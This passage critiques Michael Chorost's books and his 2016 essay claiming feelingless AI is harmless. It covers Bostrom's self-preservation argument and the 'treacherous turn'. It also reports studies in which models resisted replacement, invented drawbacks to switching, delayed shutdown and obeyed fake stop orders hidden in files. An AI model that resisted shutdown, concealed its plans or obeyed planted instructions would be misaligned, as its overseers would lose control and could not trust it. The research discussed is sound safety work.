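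Halpern's review in The New York Review of Books was much harsher. It called the book "oddly jejune" and Chorost a cheerleader who took it for granted that what had worked for him would work for everyone. His implant repaired a loss, and Halpern complained that he skipped the long debate over whether enhancing healthy people is different. The sharpest criticism was of Chorost's claim that a government would have to be more totalitarian than almost any in existence to use the World Wide Mind for overt control, and that such societies tend to die out because they are wasteful. Halpern called this "stunning political naiveté." Democracies were already monitoring people online, some five hundred companies were tracking them, and Halpern wondered whether thoughts would have corporate sponsors too. Chorost's argument deals only with overt control and doesn't address quiet surveillance, which does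 not require a totalitarian government.

Thayer's article comparing the two books is more admiring. Thayer coins the term "morphos" for the way people who rebuild their bodies with technology also change what they can say and with what authority. On this reading, Chorost moved from transforming himself to transforming whole groups in *World Wide Mind*. This describes the difference between the books well, but Thayer also treats each upgrade as adding to Chorost's authority. That is doubtful, because a second implant improved his hearing without giving him any knowledge about reading memories. Halpern's complaint that Chorost generalized too freely from his own case also applies to Thayer's argument.

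### From a Yale contract to a novel

Chorost next planned a nonfiction book on the linguistic problems of talking to extraterrestrials, and sold it to Yale University Press under the title *How to Talk to Aliens*. Chorost (2025) writes in *Writing a Social Insect Civilization* that the project began to feel empty, because in a real first contact people would be improvising with a stranger who had plans of its own, and theory might be useless. He tried adding scenes in which a particular human talked to a particular alien. When he saw that these were the best parts, he withdrew from the contract, returned the advance and started a novel with the same title.

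Chorost expected the novel to take three years, like each of his earlier books, but it took eight. He designed the aliens before he had a plot, and they turned out so alien that he could not think why they and humans would want to talk. He had ruled out war and trade as reasons because he thought them clichés. Eventually he hired a freelance editor, who made him rewrite the book for three years.

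In the finished story, an intelligent ant colony is besieging Washington, D.C. Jonah Loeb, a deaf graduate student in entomology, asks how to deal with it, and the answer is to ask it to stop. To learn how, Jonah travels with a linguist, a physicist and a neuroscientist to Formicaris, a planet where colonies of social insects have built a civilization. According to *How to Talk to Aliens*, the novel's page on Chorost's website, the neuroscientist comes to doubt that humanity will ever live alongside such beings and turns to sabotage.

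The novel has no publisher. Chorost (2025) said in a January post, *What's The Connection Between Deafness and First Contact Novels?*, that he was looking for an agent. In May he asked readers of the blog Centauri Dreams whether they knew of one, and his website still lists the book as "Available to agents." Its contents are therefore known only from his descriptions.

### How the hives think, act and talk

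Chorost calls each colony a hive. He ruled out a queen giving orders, which he considered cheating, and insects larger than those on Earth. No single insect has language or much consciousness. The thinking happens in billions of larvae that never hatch. They push their legs and antennae out through their egg casings. Where one larva's antenna meets another's foot, the antenna releases a chemical that the foot detects. Each junction acts as a synapse, and together the larvae form a brain. Chorost concedes that such a brain would be very slow. He tried writing conversations at a realistic speed, but they slowed the action too much, so he gave up strict accuracy on that point.

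Chorost spent two years working out how a hive could pick up a hammer. He decided that the hives would parasitize mammals. Each mammal wears a harness full of larvae, whose nerve fibers grow into the part of its brain that controls movement. A hive can have several dozen of these "hands" roaming the countryside. The hands still have minds of their own, so the hive gives general orders and they work out the details. Sometimes the hive and its hands disagree.

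The hives' language, Tokic, reflects this arrangement. Its speakers must mark grammatically whether they are addressing a part or a whole, much as speakers of many human languages must mark gender. Humans do not fit this distinction because a human is a mammal and so looks like a hand, but talks like a whole, and each of the four scientists is also part of a team.

Jonah is even harder to classify, because his cochlear implants run on code and make decisions of their own. He has a body part that in a sense thinks for itself, as a hive does. When a hive asks what he is and cannot understand the team's answer, it attacks, and they run for their lives. Much of *Rebuilt* is about how other people's software determined what Chorost heard. In the novel he turns this into a problem of grammar, which is a better use of it than as proof that he had become "more human."

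Some readers of Centauri Dreams argued that species with very different senses might never understand each other. Chorost replied that the problem looks large only in the abstract, and that two species with something urgent to discuss would find a way. He said he wrote the novel to show this. But the novel doesn't settle the question, because Chorost could invent a willing teacher for the humans. The hive that teaches them Tokic is an outcast whose brain is too fast for other hives and so about right for people. One reader answered Chorost with the example of a cat, whose urgent needs had produced only limited communication. It could respond to the words "food" and "out."

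### Two pictures of a collective mind

Chorost imagined the World Wide Mind as a union of people who were already complete. Each would gain something by joining, as a violinist does in an orchestra, and the larger intelligence would exist in addition to their own. In a hive, by contrast, the insects have almost no minds to contribute, and only the whole can think or speak.

By 2025 he was also more cautious about whether humanity could be a mind at all. In his post on deafness he cites research by Nicholas Christakis and James Fowler, who found that a person whose friend's friend is lonely is 25 percent more likely to be lonely. Chorost takes this as a hint that people might form a kind of "group mind," but he calls the idea unproven. When he asked Fowler what caused the effect, Fowler told him that nobody really knew.

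The harness is the closest thing in the novel to the technology of *World Wide Mind*. It connects one brain to another and carries signals both ways, and the hives use it to control animals that never agreed to wear it. Halpern thought Chorost had dismissed this danger in 2011, although Chorost does not present the hives as an answer to his critics. The hives talk to one another by crossing beams of ultrasound to make shapes in the air, not by connecting their brains. Chorost modeled their language of gestures on American Sign Language, and the humans have to learn it slowly and with many mistakes.

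## The 2016 argument that AI cannot threaten us until it has feelings

Between *World Wide Mind* and the novel, Chorost wrote about minds with no living tissue. His fullest known statement on AI is *Let Artificial Intelligence Evolve*, published in Slate on April 18, 2016. He argues that AI without feelings is harmless, and that an AI with feelings would learn morals before it became dangerous. Years of hearing through an implant had given him an interest in sensation, and in this essay he treats sensation as the basis of wanting anything.

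Chorost was answering the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Superintelligence* (2014) considers machines far more intelligent than humans in nearly every field. In the passage Chorost quotes, such a machine might "tile all of the Earth's surface with solar panels," reactors, supercomputers and rocket launchers, to realize its values as fully as possible. Chorost leaves out the start of the sentence, where Bostrom says that humans might die from "habitat destruction." The machine could kill people without hating them, by building on the land they need.

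Chorost's first argument has four premises:

1. To threaten humanity, an AI must set out to do something harmful and keep going when people resist.
2. To keep going, it must want some states of the world and dislike others.
3. Wanting requires feeling.
4. Today's software feels nothing, and computer scientists do not know how to change that.

He concludes that existing software is no threat. His second argument deals with an AI that does have feelings:

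5. People can reward and punish an AI that wants things.
6. To survive in a world dominated by humans, it must therefore develop a humanlike sense of right and wrong.
7. Once it can reason, its morality will tend to improve.
8. By the time it could cover the Earth with solar panels, it will know that doing so is wrong.

He needs both arguments, because the first says nothing about an AI with feelings and the second says nothing about one without.

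### Goals without feelings

Premise 1 is mostly reasonable. A system can do harm that nobody notices in time to resist, but people would probably step in before an accident of that kind ended humanity. Premise 3 is true by definition if wanting means preferring some states because of how they feel, as it does for Chorost. But then premise 2 needs a separate defense, because it is not obvious that only a being with feelings can keep going. A program can, without any sensation, calculate which actions make an outcome more likely, take them, and calculate again when something gets in the way.

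Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, had already described machines of this sort. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and he holds that more or less any amount of it could serve more or less any final goal, even counting the grains of sand on a beach. He then argues that almost any goal gives a machine a reason to preserve itself. If the goal extends into the future, a machine that still exists later can often act to make the goal more likely to be achieved, so it has a reason now to ensure its survival. A machine that counts sand has to stay switched on to keep counting, and so has this reason even if it places no value on survival for its own sake.

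The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had called such tendencies "basic drives." Bostrom finds the word unhelpful because it suggests a feeling like hunger. He points out that people do not usually have a drive to fill out their tax returns, but they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with other things. Chorost's remark that computers "can't even want to keep existing" therefore does not address Bostrom's argument, which does not depend on such a feeling.

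Bostrom's argument also has gaps. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that survival may help a machine achieve one goal but conflict with its others, such as respect for human preferences. To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that the machine would resist shutdown when its actions were about to cause one, even though a catastrophe would defeat many goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to work out how agents with randomly selected desires would choose, and found partial support for Bostrom, including a bias toward keeping their desires unchanged. These are good questions about which goals a machine has and how it weighs them, and they would be just as hard to answer for a machine that felt nothing.

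### What AlphaGo did

Chorost's main example of unfeeling software is AlphaGo, the Google program that had beaten the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 the month before. He says that it could "look" at a game and predict the winner "without doing any look-ahead searching at all." *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes the version that beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. In its matches, that version did search ahead. It used neural networks to guide a search through possible continuations, scored the positions it reached, and played the move it had explored most often. The networks could also play without searching, and one of them won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, though Pachi played only at amateur level.

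Chorost also says that computers have no threats, "nor rewards for that matter." AlphaGo's training began much as he describes, with a network that learned to predict human experts' moves from 30 million positions. But a copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, and the training adjusted it to win more often, using a score that engineers call a reward, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The copy came to beat the original more than 80 percent of the time. In matches, AlphaGo still used the original to propose moves, but it judged positions with another network that had learned from games the rewarded copy played against itself.

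Chorost could fairly answer that a number is not the same as pleasure, and he is probably right that AlphaGo felt nothing when it won. But that makes AlphaGo a better example for Bostrom's side, because a Go opponent spends the whole game trying to stop the program from winning, and AlphaGo repeatedly overcame that resistance without, on Chorost's own account, feeling anything. It could do this only on a Go board, where no move can prevent someone from turning it off. The example refutes the general claim that overcoming resistance requires feeling, but it provides little evidence of how far an unfeeling machine could get outside a game.

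### Water, chemistry and complexity

Chorost draws on the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger's 2003 book *Being No One* to explain why software feels nothing. Living things depend on chemistry in water, which holds molecules in suspension and helps them interact. This lets huge numbers of sensitive feedback loops run at once, including those that keep the body stable. Metzinger expected this kind of fine-grained self-regulation to remain out of reach for machines "for a long time." Chorost adds that in 2012 scientists were still struggling to model a quarter of a cubic millimeter of mouse brain.

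The obvious reply is that biology is still information processing, so another material could do the same job. Chorost answers "maybe," but argues that a system becomes only as complex as its surroundings force it to be. Living things have had to cope with extremely complex surroundings for billions of years, while computers take in and send out streams of bits.

This supports premise 4, that software feels nothing, though Metzinger argued that such machines were far off, which does not show that they are impossible. It does not support premise 2, because AlphaGo planned its games without chemistry of that complexity, even though a machine may need it to feel hungry.

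### Experiments on shutdown and replacement

*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether AI models act to stay in operation. The researchers gave 23 models 1,000 scenarios in which a company was deciding whether to replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model answered every scenario twice, once as the system in use and once as its proposed replacement. The test scores were the same both times, so a consistent model would give the same recommendation in both roles. The researchers counted how often a model recommended keeping the current system when playing that system but switching when playing the replacement.

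Thirteen of the 23 models did this more than 40 percent of the time. The rates ran from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. Models in the old system's role often invented drawbacks to switching, then dismissed them when they played the replacement. Telling one model to accept replacement lowered its rate from 76.6 to 32.1 percent.

A model that argued for whichever side it was assigned would also get a high score. The researchers checked for this by asking the models to judge the same scenarios as outsiders. The verdicts the models gave as outsiders mostly matched those they gave as the replacement, so most of the inconsistency came from their reluctance to be replaced when they took the role of the old system. This suggests that they were not arguing equally for either side, but a model could still be playing the part of a threatened system. Claude's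 low rate is not clearly a good sign, since in a further test it often agreed to be replaced by systems with weaker scores. Migliarini and colleagues say that their measure does not reveal motives and that "self" does not imply consciousness.

*How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) explains such behavior as imitation of human writing, which is full of people pleading for their lives. In its tests, longer prompts increased self-preservation language in ten of twelve models. If this explanation is right, Chorost can keep saying that the models want nothing in his sense, but a model that copies human resistance to being switched off is still resisting.

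In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested shutdown more directly. They inserted an order to stop into recordings of AI agents partway through programming work and watched what the model did next. They tested seven models with six different orders at ten points in each of 150 recordings, for a total of 63,000 trials. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the order came from an authorized person.

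The models failed to comply with the shutdown order in 0.8 percent of trials on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 percent on another, and 1.4 percent in recordings of real developers' sessions. The worst result was 11.7 percent, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the second set. In the developers' sessions, about three-fifths of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the order was genuine. In one trial, Kimi K3 confirmed an order and then asked to postpone the shutdown because its work was "complete and unsubmitted." This matches Bostrom's argument on a very small scale, since the reason to stay on came from the unfinished task.

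Many other refusals look more like caution. On the second set of tasks, the most common stated reason was that the order seemed suspicious, though Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons may not be the real ones. When the researchers removed the signature check, failures by the model Fable 5 on those tasks rose from zero to 23 percent. But obeying every order is also a fault. When the researchers hid false stop orders in files that the models had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26 of 32. Thorstad's objection to earlier shutdown experiments applies here too, because the models were not being ordered to stop doing something terrible. These experiments do not show what a model would do when its actions were about to cause a catastrophe.

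The experiments mainly cast doubt on premise 2. If the models feel nothing, as premise 4 says of software in 2016, then a system without feelings can carry on despite an order, at least occasionally and in small matters. Someone might defend premise 2 by saying that these models must have feelings, but then premise 4 is no longer true of current software. Either way, the first argument no longer shows that current AI is safe. The experiments don't test Chorost's second argument, because nobody in them tried to teach an AI morals by punishing it.

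### Punishment and good behavior

Chorost argues that an AI with feelings would learn to behave because people would punish it for behaving badly and because it would have to bargain with them for what it needed. To support the second reason, he cites Ramez Naam's point that even a superintelligent machine would need complicated and expensive factories to build faster chips, and so would have to take part in the human economy.

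In *Apocalypse A.I*, the science writer Michael Shermer (2017) gives four reasons to doubt that AI will destroy humanity. The fourth is Chorost's claim that an AI that wants anything will face punishments "from us for behaving badly." Shermer says that a computer that "wants" to make paperclips must have emotions, which repeats Chorost's mistake about goals. He also leaves out the claim that morality improves with reasoning. Without it, the quotation shows only that people might be able to punish a machine, not that the machine would become good.

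Both of Chorost's reasons apply only while people can still stop the AI. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn," in which an AI that expects resistance hides its plan until it is too strong to stop. Until then it would behave like a moral AI, so years of good behavior could not show people which kind they had. Chorost quotes Bostrom's book but does not discuss this possibility.

Chorost could reply with his own example of rats, which he notes will save a drowning companion before they eat chocolate, and presumably not because they fear punishment. If an AI acquired real concern for others the way animals did, it might keep that concern after it became powerful. But then its good behavior would come from how it evolved, and punishment by people would matter much less.

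### Evolving a moral machine

Chorost believes that sensations evolved as shortcuts. Eating feels good and hunger feels bad, so an animal does not have to work out what is good for it. He proposes creating an AI with sensations by repeating this evolution in a "lethally complex" environment. Robots with sensors and manipulators would have to cope with threats, and those that coped well would make more robots and pass on what worked.

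Chorost borrows the robots from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who imagined "robot bushes" with limbs that branch repeatedly, ending in billions or trillions of manipulators small enough to handle molecules. Such a robot could read a whole book at once by feeling the print. The setting, a large spaceship with a sealed ecosystem, comes from Kim Stanley Robinson's science fiction. The robots would live in the soil and adjust it microbe by microbe. Successful ones would copy themselves, and the rest would be recycled. Chorost thinks this might eventually produce robots with sensations, and then simple moral intuitions, beginning with "energy is good, no energy is bad."

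The writer Abbas Raza had made the same connection between evolution and motives the year before. *The Values Of Artificial Intelligence* (Raza, 2015) argues that only a full Darwinian process, with reproduction, variation and selection, could give an AI purposes of its own. An AI that people program, or copy from the human brain, would have whatever values they chose for it. Raza concludes that AI will not threaten humanity because nobody will put it through that process, but Chorost wants to do so. If both are right that an AI without its own purposes is harmless, Chorost's experiment would create the kind of AI that might be dangerous.

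SelfAwarePatterns' *Let artificial intelligence evolve?*, a blog post about the essay, makes this complaint. It fully accepts Chorost's first argument but calls the second "dangerously naive." It argues that evolution has no tendency to produce humans, citing Steven Pinker's view that human-level intelligence was as improbable as an elephant's trunk. Lethal surroundings would most likely produce something that was merely good at surviving. If it were intelligent, it might have "the morality of a shark," an evolutionarily successful animal that eats its siblings in the womb. The blogger adds in the comments that human ideas of good come from being a social species, which evolved machines might not be.

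This is the best objection to the proposal, and the spaceship strengthens it. Chorost mentions no people on board, and the robots would be selected for looking after soil. Even if they became kind to one another, they would have had no reason to become kind to humans.

His confidence may come from a broader belief that evolution has a direction. In *Where Thomas Nagel Went Wrong*, an essay for the Chronicle of Higher Education, Chorost (2013) discusses Nagel's criticism of evolutionary theory and describes attempts to measure whether life becomes more complex. Robert Hazen and Jack Szostak proposed counting an organism's functions and relationships relative to its environment. The astrophysicist Eric Chaisson proposed measuring how much energy flows through each gram of a system per second, and argues that this has increased as new species have emerged. Such a trend would make complex robots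 a little more likely, but not moral ones, because energy flow doesn't measure kindness.

### The escalator of reason

Chorost's last step comes from the Princeton philosopher Peter Singer's book *The Expanding Circle*. Suppose one member of a tribe claims more nuts than another. The other asks why, and "because" is not good enough. Once people have to give reasons, others can question them, and a reason that justifies one person's share may also justify another's. Singer calls this an escalator because reasoning pushes people to consider the interests of more and more people. Chorost adds Pinker's evidence that violence has declined over the long run, even counting the Second World War. He also quotes John Smart, who thinks that AIs would be "vastly more responsible" than people, though Smart assumes that morality arises inevitably in all intelligent groups.

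In the example of the nuts, the chief has to give good reasons because bad ones may start a revolt. A superintelligence that had nothing to fear from a revolt would not have to justify itself to anyone. It could also follow a moral argument without caring about the conclusion, as Bostrom had pointed out in 2012. Even if the escalator works, it is slow. Chorost's example runs from nineteenth-century abolitionists to twenty-first-century gay-rights activists. Humans are his only example of a species that has gone very far on it, and they learned to make weapons that could kill millions long before they reached the top. Their history is poor support for premise 8, which requires morality to develop before the power to do great harm.

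Chorost says that Singer "did not consider A.I.s," but Singer wrote about them that same month in a World Economic Forum article, *Can artificial intelligence be ethical?* (2016). He calls teaching ethics to a machine more intelligent than people "a far more daunting task" than programming driverless cars, and he does not suggest that reasoning will accomplish this. He retells Bostrom's fable of the sparrows who set out to raise an owl before working out how to tame one, and advises people not to be so impatient. Chorost's plan resembles the sparrows' because he would evolve the robots first and rely on their morals later.

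More important for Chorost's conclusion, Singer (2015) also argues in *The logic of effective altruism* that replacing humans with some other conscious, intelligent life would not in itself be a catastrophe, considered impartially. For him, it depends on whether the machines would promote the wellbeing of all sentient beings, including themselves. An AI that fully followed Singer's reasoning might therefore decide that the world would be better with more machines like itself and fewer people. Chorost relies on Singer but assumes that a moral AI would be safe for humans, which Singer's argument does not guarantee.
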